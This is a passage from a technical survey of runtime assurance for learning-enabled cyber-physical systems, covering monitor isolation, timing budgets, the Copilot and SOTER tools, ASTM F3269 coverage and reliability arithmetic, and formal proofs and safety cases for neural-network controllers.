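*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, proposes writing such limits into the contracts between components. Foundation models can interpret scenes and propose plans, but they are too large and open-ended to verify as a whole. The agenda therefore separates a learned controller's capability from its authority. The controller may use all it has learned to propose actions, but it may affect the machine only while the assumptions behind the safety argument hold.

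Those assumptions may concern sensor quality, weather, delays, or how far the inputs differ from the training data. The agenda also calls for perception components that report an object, such as a pedestrian, to include their evidence, their uncertainty, and the place, time and conditions for which the report is valid. If an assumption fails or the uncertainty is too great, the component should report the object as unknown so that later software does not treat a guess as a fact.

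The response can become stricter as uncertainty grows. The system may first narrow the permitted operating conditions, such as by lowering a delivery drone's speed limit. It may then block individual actions, such as a descent towards a landing site that the drone cannot see clearly, and finally hand control to a verified safe controller. The system can therefore act when it no longer has grounds for trusting the network, before it breaks a safety rule. The agenda does not treat the uncertainty estimates, or the thresholds that engineers set by testing, as safety guarantees.

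The proposal has the same weakness as the monitors that would carry it out. A clock can show whether the drone is flying in permitted hours, but the system cannot check the assumption "the distance error is below 4 metres" without another measurement. If the perception network leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, the planner's reasoning may be correct for that description but wrong for the actual street. The agenda lists this gap between the physical world and its symbolic description among its main unsolved problems, and reports no measurements of how well a complete system of this kind would detect failures of its assumptions.

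## Building the gate so that it acts in time

A switching rule protects the machine only if the monitor, the gate and the recovery function run on time in every cycle. These parts often share a computer with the learned component, which can then stop them from running even if it never issues a dangerous command.

### Keeping the trusted parts running

Suppose the delivery drone runs its network, monitor and recovery function on one processor in a loop, where each program returns control to the loop when it finishes. Clark and colleagues call this cooperative scheduling. If the network's program hangs, it never returns control, so the monitor can't run to detect the problem. The motors keep turning at the last thrust values they received.

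An operating system that can interrupt programs solves that problem but not others. If the network's software writes past the end of its own memory, it may overwrite the monitor's limits, such as the largest permitted tilt. The software can also flood the data bus and delay a recovery command. On a bus that carries 5,000 messages a second, a command queued behind 1,000 messages waits 0.2 seconds.

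Giving the monitor the highest priority is not enough either, because it may need a resource that a low-priority logging program has locked. If a medium-priority program then interrupts the logging program, the monitor has to wait for both. This is called priority inversion, and Clark and colleagues cite a bug on the Mars Pathfinder mission as an example.

Neural networks make isolation more important. They usually run on Linux with large software libraries, which give attackers many targets, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* points out. The graphics processors that speed up networks also have highly variable delays, though the average delay is short.

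Engineers can isolate the trusted parts in four main ways. They can run them on a separate processor, under an operating system that gives each program a fixed memory area and fixed time slots, or under a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs several operating systems on one computer. They can also build the monitor as a circuit, usually on a configurable chip called an FPGA. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) mentions that R2U2, the monitoring tool from the taxiing study, can run on an FPGA.

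| Means | What it separates | What the parts may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processor | Processing time and memory | Bus, sensors, power supply | Extra weight, power and message delay |
| Partitioned operating system | Time slots and memory areas | Operating system, cache, memory bus | The monitor has to wait for its slot |
| Hypervisor | Whole operating systems, each with its own cores and memory | Hypervisor, cache, memory bus | Complicated configuration, fewer resources for each side |
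| Dedicated hardware | The monitor's logic | Bus, sensors, power supply | Suits simple checks, and changes take longer |

A monitor that runs for 10 milliseconds in every 50 may have to wait 40 milliseconds for its next slot before it can react.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* argues that separate computers are unsuitable for machines with tight weight and power limits, and that hypervisors are becoming the usual solution. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the hypervisor they used. If the check is a short formula, a small separate processor may be enough, and it is easier to assess because there is no hypervisor to examine. A monitor that simulates long recoveries needs a faster computer, which strengthens the case for using a hypervisor to share one.

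None of these methods stops a component from flooding a shared bus. The gate needs its own connection to the actuator, or a bus on which each component can send only in its own time slots.

### A timing budget

The car in the earlier examples needs 46.5 metres to stop from 20 metres per second if the reaction time is 0.2 seconds. Engineers have to show that the hardware and software can meet that figure. They do this by adding up the longest delay at each stage, because all the long delays can occur together. The numbers here are illustrative, for a monitor that checks 20 times a second:

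| Stage | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Sensor sampling: the danger arises just after one measurement, so the monitor must wait for the next | 50 ms |
| Transfer of the measurement to the monitor | 10 ms |
| Monitor computation | 20 ms |
| Switching: the gate selects the recovery command and sends it | 20 ms |
| Actuator response: the brakes build up pressure | 100 ms |
| Total | 200 ms |

If the monitor misses one cycle, it detects the danger 50 milliseconds later and the total rises to 250 milliseconds. The car then needs 48.2 metres, so if the monitor still triggers at 46.5 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 4 metres per second (15 kilometres per hour). To tolerate one missed cycle, engineers must use 0.25 seconds in the reaction-time rule and accept earlier interventions.

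A timing budget on paper can leave out delays in the real machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports tests of a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path and had a monitor that ran every 50 milliseconds. In 4,000 simulated runs with the equations used to design the monitor, predicting one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within that limit. On the real robot, with injected faults, the same prediction let it stray 5.4 to 11.4 metres, depending on the controller and the path.

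The researchers attribute such failures to effects that the simple equations leave out. Predicting ten cycles (half a second) ahead prevented all but three violations, and with fifteen cycles the robot never strayed more than 0.7 metres. The longer prediction also made the monitor intervene earlier. Engineers should therefore measure the whole delay on the machine, from an injected fault to the change in its motion.

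### Worst-case execution time

For computation, the budget must use the monitor's worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take to finish on particular hardware. Clark and colleagues describe two ways to find it. Engineers can time many runs, but the tests may miss the slowest path through the program. They can also calculate an upper limit from a model of the program and the processor, but this is difficult because modern processors are hard to predict.

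The monitor's execution time depends partly on the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose the monitor reads 10,000 values, and each read takes 1 nanosecond from the cache or 100 nanoseconds from main memory. The reads then take between 0.01 and 1 millisecond, depending on what ran before. On a chip with several cores, a neural network on one core can push the monitor's data out of a shared cache and occupy the memory bus while the monitor runs, so the monitor's execution time also depends on a program that engineers have not verified. Some hypervisors reduce this effect by reserving part of the cache and memory bandwidth for each program.

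In the robot study, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, about 150 times as long. The worst case was less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond cycle, but it is the longest time the researchers measured, not a proven limit.

Execution time is especially hard to limit for monitors that solve nonlinear optimisation problems or calculate reachable sets every cycle. Engineers can stop the calculation at a deadline and treat an unfinished check as a rejection, as Black-Box Simplex does.

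### Holding commands or letting them pass

In synchronous monitoring, the gate holds each command until the monitor has checked it. In asynchronous monitoring, the command takes effect immediately, and the monitor reacts if the check then fails. Clark and colleagues note that synchronous monitoring can give more assurance because it can block a dangerous action, but that it usually slows the system more.

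If a drone's motors receive 400 commands a second, a synchronous check that takes 1 millisecond delays each command by 1 millisecond, which the flight controller has to tolerate. If the check takes 20 milliseconds, holding commands until it finishes makes the drone hard to control. An asynchronous monitor lets commands through while it checks them, so about eight reach the motors before the first result is available. That is acceptable if the drone can still recover and the time budget includes the 20 milliseconds.

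Asynchronous monitoring is not acceptable for an irreversible command, such as releasing a parcel. The same machine can therefore use synchronous monitoring for the parcel latch and asynchronous monitoring for the motors.

### How the monitor gets its observations

Engineers can add instructions called probes to the observed program to report its variables to the monitor. Probes can report values that never leave the program, such as a neural network's activity. But they can change the program's timing, and adding them to a safety-critical program may mean certifying it again. A probe also stops reporting if the program hangs, so the monitor has to treat missing data as a fault.

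A monitor can instead observe the bus passively. Clark and colleagues describe BusMOP, a research tool that runs monitors on an FPGA and reads the traffic on a computer's PCI bus. It takes no processing time from the observed program, but it can use only the data that components send over the bus. That data is often enough for a gate that checks commands against a trusted state estimate.

Some monitors sample values at fixed times instead of recording every change. This limits the overhead, but bad timing can cause false alarms and missed violations. Suppose a variable must repeat the sequence 0, 1, 1. If it does but the monitor misses the second 0, the monitor reads 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises a false alarm. If the variable wrongly goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the monitor reads the first 1 twice, the sequence looks correct. Sampling works better for physical quantities such as speed, which change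 slowly compared with how fast a processor runs.

#### Copilot

Copilot is an open-source NASA tool for writing monitors that use sampling. Goodloe, Scott and Perez write in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that work on it began in 2008. Early versions couldn't handle the data structures common in embedded software, and flight engineers found the tool clumsy, so the team rewrote most of it. A companion tool, Ogma, now generates the code that connects a monitor to NASA's flight software frameworks or to the Robot Operating System (ROS), because mistakes in that code can also cause failures.

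In Copilot, an engineer uses streams, which are series with one value per time step, to describe the property to be monitored. Copilot turns this description into C code or an FPGA design. The C code has no loops or recursive calls, and each stored stream has a fixed-length buffer. The monitor therefore uses a fixed amount of memory, and its execution time varies only with the hardware.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that averages five temperature readings and turns the heating on when the average falls below 18 degrees. The engineer has to supply five starting values, here 19.5 degrees each, so the monitor never uses uninitialised memory.

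The example also shows how smoothing uses up reaction time. If the temperature drops suddenly from 19.5 to 17 degrees, the average falls below 18 only when it includes four of the new readings. The code tests the average before it stores the latest reading, so the trigger comes four steps after the first low reading. This delay is acceptable for a thermostat, but at 20 steps a second it would take 0.2 seconds, the car's entire time budget.

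A separate program, CopilotVerifier, tries to prove that the C code behaves exactly as the description requires. While developing it, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors. In one case, the C code for the sign function returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A drone monitor that used this function to detect a climb would have treated level flight as climbing.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors gave advance warning of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team used proofs to verify the C code, and tests showed that the monitors didn't crash and used limited time and memory. The proofs depend on the function that a monitor calls when it triggers being correct. In a runtime assurance system, that function would operate the gate, so engineers have to verify it separately.

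### SOTER and the cost of late scheduling

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework that generates part of the runtime assurance system. The programmer supplies an advanced controller, a safe controller, a checking period Δ and tests for the safe set. The compiler generates a decision module, which switches to the safe controller if any possible commands could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ. One Δ allows for the wait until the next check, and the other for the wait until the safe controller runs. In one code example, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the module looks 300 milliseconds ahead.

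Each module starts with the safe controller and switches to the advanced controller only when no command could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ. Desai's team built three such modules for a surveillance drone, to protect its flight between waypoints, its battery and its route planner. They assumed fixed, known obstacles, no wind and accurate state estimates.

The software ran on a real drone and in simulation. On a course with four waypoints, the drone took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, but that controller could cause collisions. The drone took 14 seconds with runtime assurance and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone.

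In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres, the safe controllers prevented 109 potential failures. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96 percent of the time. However, the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer had not run it in time. If the crashes are in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, almost one takeover in four failed.

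The crashes do not contradict SOTER's safety proof, because the proof assumes that every program runs on schedule. The tests used ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee this. Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system, which is designed to meet deadlines, could prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work.

### A hypervisor between the network and the machine

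*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design with much stricter separation. The design uses boards with an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip, which combines several processor cores with an FPGA. A hypervisor called CLARE divides each board into two domains. The "rich" domain runs the neural network under Linux. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and the safe controller, and only it can send commands to the motors.

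#### The pendulum

In the first use case, a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a rod balanced upright at the arm's end. The safe domain runs a real-time operating system on one core, and Linux runs on three. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4.

The researchers used an ellipsoid to approximate the set of states from which the safe controller can recover. The monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where x contains the two angles and their rates of change and the matrix P defines the ellipsoid. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks whether the network has sent a fresh command, so it can detect when Linux misses a deadline.

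When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the safe controller recovered it. Over 10,000 samples, calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. The path from the safe domain through Linux and the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The longest time left only 0.02 milliseconds to spare in the 4-millisecond cycle, so a rare longer delay could overrun the cycle. Because the monitor detects missing commands, such a delay should reduce performance but not safety.

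Another weakness is that the monitor tests the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could take the rod beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but left out prediction because time and computing resources were limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

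#### The rover

The second use case is a small rover that drives down a corridor. Its network uses lidar distances, and its camera detects the marker at the end. The monitor uses only the lidar. As obstacles get closer, the safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stops the rover until a person approves a restart. Both of the rover's domains run Linux, so its safe domain has weaker timing guarantees than the pendulum's.

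When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. More than 99 percent of 10,000 test messages between the domains made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. The safe domain's main program met its deadline in all 3,000 measured cycles.

The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed to 2 metres per second. The safe controller limited the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end without a collision. But the researchers had kept the side zones small to avoid false stops, partly because the network could not normally exceed 1 metre per second. One successful run does not show that these zones are large enough at the higher speed. The researchers also changed only the network's output and did not try to break through the hypervisor.

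Isolation made the rover harder to build. The engineers had to assign each network and USB port to one domain, and the safe domain needed two cores. They also needed several attempts to make communication between the domains reliable and fast.

### How implementations fail

A correct switching rule can still fail because of mistakes in the surrounding software and hardware. Most of these mistakes have no effect in normal operation, so engineers have to cause failures deliberately to find them.

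| Failure | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stale command after a switch | The actuator carries out the network's commands after the gate has switched | Have the network send a distinctive, harmless value, force a switch, and record every command the actuator receives |
| Recovery function with uninitialised or outdated state | The machine lurches just after a takeover | Force takeovers right after start-up and after long runs, and compare the first commands with correct ones |
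| Silent monitor read as approval | Nothing unusual happens until a danger arises and the gate does not act | Stop the monitor while the network is in control, and check that the recovery function takes over within the budget |
| Attacker reaches the monitor | Limits change unexpectedly, or interventions stop | Give testers full control of the network's side, and have them try to alter, delay or imitate the monitor |
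| Recovery function runs late | The log shows a timely switch, but the machine still breaks the rule, as in SOTER | Load all cores, the memory and the bus to their limits, inject a fault, and time the actuator's response |
| Redundant computers disagree | One computer switches and another does not | Shift one computer's clock in small steps and compare the decisions |

Stale commands usually come from a queue between the network and the actuator. The pendulum's design reduces this risk with a port that holds only the newest command. If a queue holds more than one command, the gate has to empty it when it switches.

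Outdated state is harder to spot, because running the recovery function in the background can cause it. Suppose the recovery function corrects the drone's height by changing thrust by 2 percent per second for each metre of error. If the network holds the drone one metre above the recovery function's target for 20 seconds, the function accumulates a correction of −40 percent, which has no effect while the network is in control. When the recovery function takes over, it applies that correction and the drone drops. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the accumulated correction at each switch so that the commanded thrust matches what the motors are already producing.

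A crashed monitor is dangerous if the gate keeps reading its last stored "safe" value. Each approval should therefore apply to one numbered command and expire after a short time. When no valid approval arrives, the gate must switch to the recovery function, which must work without the monitor.

Very small timing errors can make redundant computers disagree. Clark and colleagues cite fault-injection experiments at Honeywell in which a computer sent messages slightly too early. Computers with slightly fast clocks accepted the messages, while those with slower clocks rejected them. If the message is an order to switch, the computers that reject it may keep following the network.

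A retrained network may be larger and use more cache, memory bandwidth and bus time, so engineers have to repeat the timing tests after retraining, even if the trusted code has not changed.

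## Showing that the protection is sufficient

The switching rule, the sensor checks and the timing tests each guard against one way a gate can fail. An assessor must decide whether together they protect the machine well enough for it to operate. Because the neural network remains unverified, most of the evidence has to come from the trusted parts.

### What the ASTM standard requires

For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes much of that evidence. ASTM's catalogue listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), now has the status "historical". The 2021 edition is still intended mainly for unmanned aircraft, but it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems.

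The ASTM standard contains 32 numbered requirements. A designer adapts them to the particular system, writes the adapted requirements into the specification of the larger system, and verifies them by accepted engineering methods. ASTM sets no maximum failure rate.

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. One of the numbered requirements states that the recovery function "should" inform the monitor when it cannot produce an output, so this notification is optional. An assessor would be wise to insist on it anyway, because another requirement obliges the designer to detect and handle failures of the trusted parts.

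The standard also says that the runtime assurance system has failed if the machine leaves the predefined bounds of acceptable behaviour, even if the complex function caused the problem. The monitor's trigger threshold lies inside those bounds. A test therefore shows safe operation if the complex function never crosses the threshold, if it crosses the threshold and regains control after a recovery, or if the recovery function holds the machine within the bounds without ever bringing it back inside the threshold.

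Nagarajan and colleagues give the rule that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. This level determines how strictly engineers have to specify, review and test those parts. The published standard leaves the choice of level to a safety assessment, which should start from the hazard that a failure of the complex function would cause.

An assessor who wants a failure probability for the gate needs evidence beyond its assurance level. Hook and colleagues point out that even certified software has not been exhaustively tested or shown to be free of defects.

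### Coverage at every operating point

An operating point is a combination of conditions such as height, speed and distance from an obstacle. F3269 expresses coverage as a formula over such points:

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of points where one recovery function works, and each D_M is the set of points where one monitor works. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the points they share. Engineers have to establish these sets before deployment.

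Suppose a delivery drone is meant to fly between the ground and 120 metres. Its recovery function can level it from any attitude but may lose 30 metres of height. Its monitor depends on a height sensor that works up to 100 metres. The protection therefore covers only 30 to 100 metres. The engineers can fit a better sensor or forbid flight above 100 metres. Forbidding flight below 30 metres would stop the drone from delivering parcels.

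A second recovery function could fill part of the lower gap. It might need only 3 metres to stop a descent, provided the drone is nearly level and sinking no faster than 3 metres per second. The network would then be allowed to fly the drone between 3 and 30 metres within those limits. Below 3 metres, the drone needs another fallback, such as an automatic vertical landing on ground it has already confirmed to be clear.

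The limit for the first recovery function has to be higher than 30 metres. If the drone is sinking at 10 metres per second and the reaction time is 0.2 seconds, it loses 2 metres before the recovery starts. If the height measurement can also be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor has to trigger at 35 metres above the ground, or at 55 metres over trees 20 metres tall. The monitor has to enforce this limit because a rule in the operating manual will not stop a network from commanding a descent.

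The formula can also count a point as covered when nothing protects it. For example, at some height the only working monitor might check the geofence, while the only available recovery function is a pull-up. The point belongs to both sides of the formula, but pulling up will not keep the drone inside the fence. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter condition, in which the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery function. Engineers can meet it by calculating the coverage separately for each hazard.

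### How often the protection may fail

Engineers can work out how reliable the protection has to be from the target for the whole machine. Suppose a learned controller misbehaves dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Each time the protection has to act is a demand, and p is the probability that it fails on a demand. Then

10⁻³ per hour × p ≤ 10⁻⁹ per hour, so p ≤ 10⁻⁶

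The protection is allowed one failure in a million demands. The monitor, the gate and the recovery function share this allowance, because the failure of any one of them can lose the machine. If they share it equally, each is allowed about one failure in three million demands.

Hidden faults use up the allowance quickly. Suppose the gate contains a relay that breaks once in 100,000 hours on average, and the crew tests it before every ten-hour flight. At a random moment in flight, the probability that it has already broken is about 5 in 100,000, which is 50 times the whole allowance. The relay would need a test at least every 12 minutes to stay within the allowance.

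#### Testing the figure

If the protection fails with probability p on each demand, the probability of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁶, this falls to 5 percent after about three million demands, so testers need that many without a failure to have 95 percent confidence that p is no higher than 10⁻⁶. If the protection fails once, they need about 4.7 million demands in total.

At one demand in 1,000 hours, three million demands would take three billion hours to occur in service, the same flight time that testers would need to demonstrate the target without any gate. Testers therefore have to create the demands by injecting dangerous commands. If each trial takes ten seconds, one test rig can complete three million in just under a year.

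The result applies only to demands like those in the test. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) find it difficult to assess how well techniques such as runtime monitoring and simulation work, and propose the concept of assurance efficacy to address this.

#### Faults that defeat both sides at once

The multiplication is valid only if the protection is no more likely to fail when the controller misbehaves than at any other time. A shared sensor can violate this condition. A wrong reading from a position sensor may cause the network to steer towards an obstacle and the monitor to approve the command. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

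Let c be the share of demands in which the same fault also disables the protection. The rate of catastrophic failures is then

10⁻³ × (c + (1 − c) × p)

With p at one in a million, the result depends almost entirely on c:

| Share of demands with a common fault | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| None | one in 1 billion hours |
| 1 in 1 million | one in about 500 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | one in about 10 million hours |
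| 1 in 100 | one in about 100,000 hours |

If 1 percent of demands involve a sensor fault that also affects the gate, the machine's failure rate is 10,000 times its target. Even perfect gate software would leave the rate at one failure in 100,000 hours. A second, independent sensor that exposed 99 percent of the shared faults would reduce it to about one in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target.

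Injected commands may never reveal this problem. If the test rig always gives the monitor the true position, three million successful trials provide no information about position faults. Testers have to inject sensor faults too, but they can inject only those they have thought of. Real demands would include faults they haven't thought of. About 300 real demands without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that c is below 1 percent, but at one demand per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 300,000 hours.

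### Proofs with an unknown controller

A mathematical proof can cover more cases than any test campaign. NASA researchers have written a general proof for Simplex in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues describe the machine as a hybrid program, which is a formal model of a hybrid system. The learned controller can remain a black box in this model.

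Let S be the safety property, M the condition that the monitor checks, and G a condition from which the recovery function can safely take over. The rule says that S always holds if engineers can prove three things:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does either M or G.
2. If the learned controller runs from a safe state under monitoring, S still holds afterwards, and if M has failed, G holds.
3. If the recovery function starts when G holds, S continues to hold for as long as it runs.

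In the model, the controller can run for up to τ seconds after the monitor's last successful check of M, so the proof has to account for everything the controller could do in that time.

Their example is a vehicle that starts at rest and must stop a distance D before a wall at position W. The controller may accelerate in any way up to a limit A, and the brakes slow the vehicle at the same rate A. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates fully over the first half of the available distance and needs the second half to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger no later than

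s = (√(A(W − D)) − Aτ)² / 2A

Suppose a vehicle starts from rest with 50 metres available, accelerates and brakes at A = 2 metres per second squared, and is checked at least every half second. The last point at which the monitor can allow further acceleration is 20.25 metres from the start. Half a second later the vehicle may be at 25 metres and moving at 10 metres per second, and it then needs the remaining 25 metres to stop.

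The paper's printed formula leaves out A in two places and is correct only when A is 1. With the numbers above, it would allow the vehicle to reach 45 metres before the position check triggered. The monitor's separate speed limit of 10 metres per second would trigger earlier, but the vehicle could still overshoot by 10.5 metres.

#### Three drone examples

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, apply the framework to drones and extend it so that the learned controller can regain control. In their first example, one drone follows another and must stay more than a distance D behind it. Both fly at speeds between V_min and V_max, and the follower can brake at a rate A. If the leader is flying at V_min and the follower at V_max, the monitor needs a gap of at least

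D + (V_max − V_min)τ + (V_max − V_min)² / 2A

Here too, the paper prints a different condition, which subtracts Aτ²/2 where it should add (V_max − V_min)τ, so it allows a smaller gap when the monitor checks less often. Suppose the speeds range from 10 to 20 metres per second, the follower brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the checks are one second apart and D is 10 metres. The required gap is 30 metres, but the printed condition allows any gap over 17.5. From 18 metres, the gap could shrink to 8 before the next check.

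PVS does not accept a false proof, so the statements it checked must differ from the printed ones or include assumptions that the papers leave out. An assessor should compare the condition in the flight software with the one in the public proof files, because a machine-checked proof does not catch copying errors.

In the second example, a drone moves sideways to avoid another aircraft flying straight towards it. In the third, a fixed-wing aircraft that leaves its safe region turns and flies back to the centre. The region needs a margin at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the largest turning radius.

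The proofs hold for any controller, but only if the machine and its surroundings meet certain conditions. The vehicle's acceleration or the drones' speeds must stay below stated limits, the monitor must check often enough, and the recovery must work exactly as modelled. The oncoming aircraft in the second example never turns. The equations for the third contain no wind, although a wind of 5 metres per second would carry the aircraft 100 metres during a 20-second turn. The models also assume exact measurements and include only the delay between checks, though engineers can allow for computing and actuator delays by including them in τ. Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

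#### The CubeSat

In *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control*, Gross, Clark and colleagues (2016) studied a Simplex-based system that points a small satellite built from six standard ten-centimetre units. They proved that the outputs of the verified controller, the decision module and the whole runtime assurance system never violate a set of safety properties.

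These properties describe the actuators' limits, so the proof shows that the actuators can carry out every command. A clamp ensures the same. The proof does not by itself show that the satellite points in the right direction, since a satellite can tumble while every command stays in range. As is usual for such proofs, the result also depends on the flight software and hardware matching the model.

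### Safety arguments

A proof applies to a model of the machine, so an assessor also needs reasons to believe that the model represents the machine accurately. A safety argument, or assurance case, sets out the main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. Engineers have made such arguments, or the analyses they rest on, for several uncertified controllers.

#### A filter under the military airworthiness handbook

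The US military's handbook MIL-HDBK-516C lists airworthiness criteria and ways of verifying each one. Its methods rely on engineers being able to verify a controller directly against the aircraft. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), an AFRL-supported study, examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a neural-network controller with an active set invariance filter could not satisfy in this way. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation showing that the software does not contribute to hazards, and 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify every function of the system.

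For these criteria, they replaced direct verification with an argument. Its main claim is that the network and filter together send safe commands even when the network's own command is unsafe. This holds if every command passes through the filter and the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. To do this, the filter needs an algorithm that finds such a command in time. It also needs barrier functions that are correct for the real aircraft and that a single command can satisfy simultaneously.

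Much of the evidence concerns the barrier functions. It includes models of the vehicle and of disturbances, known delays, a reviewed mathematical derivation, simulations of unusual conditions, and checks that the simulator is valid. Rowanhill and colleagues report 51 pieces of evidence in total, but their counts by type add up to 55.

The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3 because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. For example, a filter that prevents collisions does not address engine fires. Rowanhill and colleagues also did not have time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. Their work shows how an applicant could argue compliance, but experts and regulators would still have to accept the argument.

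#### The Have Leash hazard analysis

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, looked for weaknesses in a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", before anyone built the system. In the test, a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside the test range. A separate envelope monitor checks values such as speed and angle of attack, and gives control to a safety pilot if one exceeds its limit. The pilot can also take over at any time.

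In this kind of analysis, engineers diagram every command and measurement that passes between the parts of a system. For each one, they ask what would happen if it were wrong or missing, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. This finds failures that can occur even when every component works as designed, which would not appear in a list of broken parts.

The analysis showed, for example, that the pilot may need to enter new geofence limits during the flight. The system therefore has to check that the aircraft is far enough from the fence and from the lead aircraft before the network takes control. If the filter fails, it must send an error signal that automatically switches control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues left the designers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms.

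The design also has a possible common-cause failure, because the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same reports of the two aircraft's positions. If the lead aircraft's reported position is wrong by 100 feet, the network may fly too close and the filter may let it. The envelope monitor will not react if the aircraft's speed and angle of attack are normal. Both aircraft must check that the reports are reasonable, but a 100-foot error can pass that check.

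The remaining protection is people, chiefly the safety pilot, looking out of the window. This is one reason the plan allows flights only in daylight and good visibility. An operational version without a pilot on board would need another independent measurement of the distance.

#### The light-aircraft autopilot

In the light-aircraft strategy, a certified monitor disconnects an uncertified autopilot and the pilot takes over. Hook and colleagues outline four arguments for its safety:

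| Argument | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety | The pilot's training and certification |
| The autopilot works only under the pilot's authority | Certified logic lets only the pilot engage it and lets the pilot disconnect it at any time |
| The autopilot cannot operate in an unsafe region | The safe region is known, and the monitor disconnects the autopilot outside it |
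| The autopilot cannot take the aircraft into an unsafe region | The monitor disconnects it early enough for the pilot to recover |

The fourth argument is the hardest to support, because it depends on how quickly and how well a person reacts. If a pilot failed to recover after one disconnection in 100, an autopilot that misbehaved once in 1,000 hours would cause a loss about once in 100,000 hours. Pilots would also want the autopilot most when they are disoriented at night or in cloud, when they are least able to take over from it. Hook and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a whole-aircraft parachute as one alternative.

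Hook and colleagues set a more modest goal than one failure in a billion hours. The system must not reduce confidence in an existing light aircraft, which already flies without an autopilot. An assessor would have to weigh the losses the autopilot prevents against those it causes. They offered the four arguments as examples and left a complete safety case to later work.

### The position of regulators

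The FAA has taken part in this work for years. Two of its specialists helped write the light-aircraft strategy, and another helped draft F3269. NASA and the FAA also sought the research that led to *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020). The study compared the engineering work for runtime assurance with ordinary certification practice, using the flight and propulsion controls of an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft.

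This involvement does not amount to approval. F3269 states that, when it was written, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The drafters also suggest using monitored limits, such as a geofence, to reduce the assessed risk in Europe's "specific" category, but this is not a ruling by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

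These documents date from 2016 to 2021, so they do not show how the FAA or EASA treats runtime assurance for machine learning in 2025 and 2026. An applicant has to obtain the authority's current policy and agree with the authority on what the larger system is and what evidence will count.

### How much assurance the learned part needs

Some assurance of the learned component still seems worthwhile, even though the PVS proofs hold for any controller within the stated limits. The 2022 tutorial on runtime assurance, whose lead author works at AFRL, says that the method should add to confidence in the main controller and not replace it. Hook and colleagues report a similar finding from an AFRL programme. They write that the controller "need not be a total black box", and that the certification case is stronger with some evidence that it works in part of the flight envelope under stated conditions.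 Rowanhill and colleagues also keep a set of controller properties in their argument, though a simpler set than direct verification would require.

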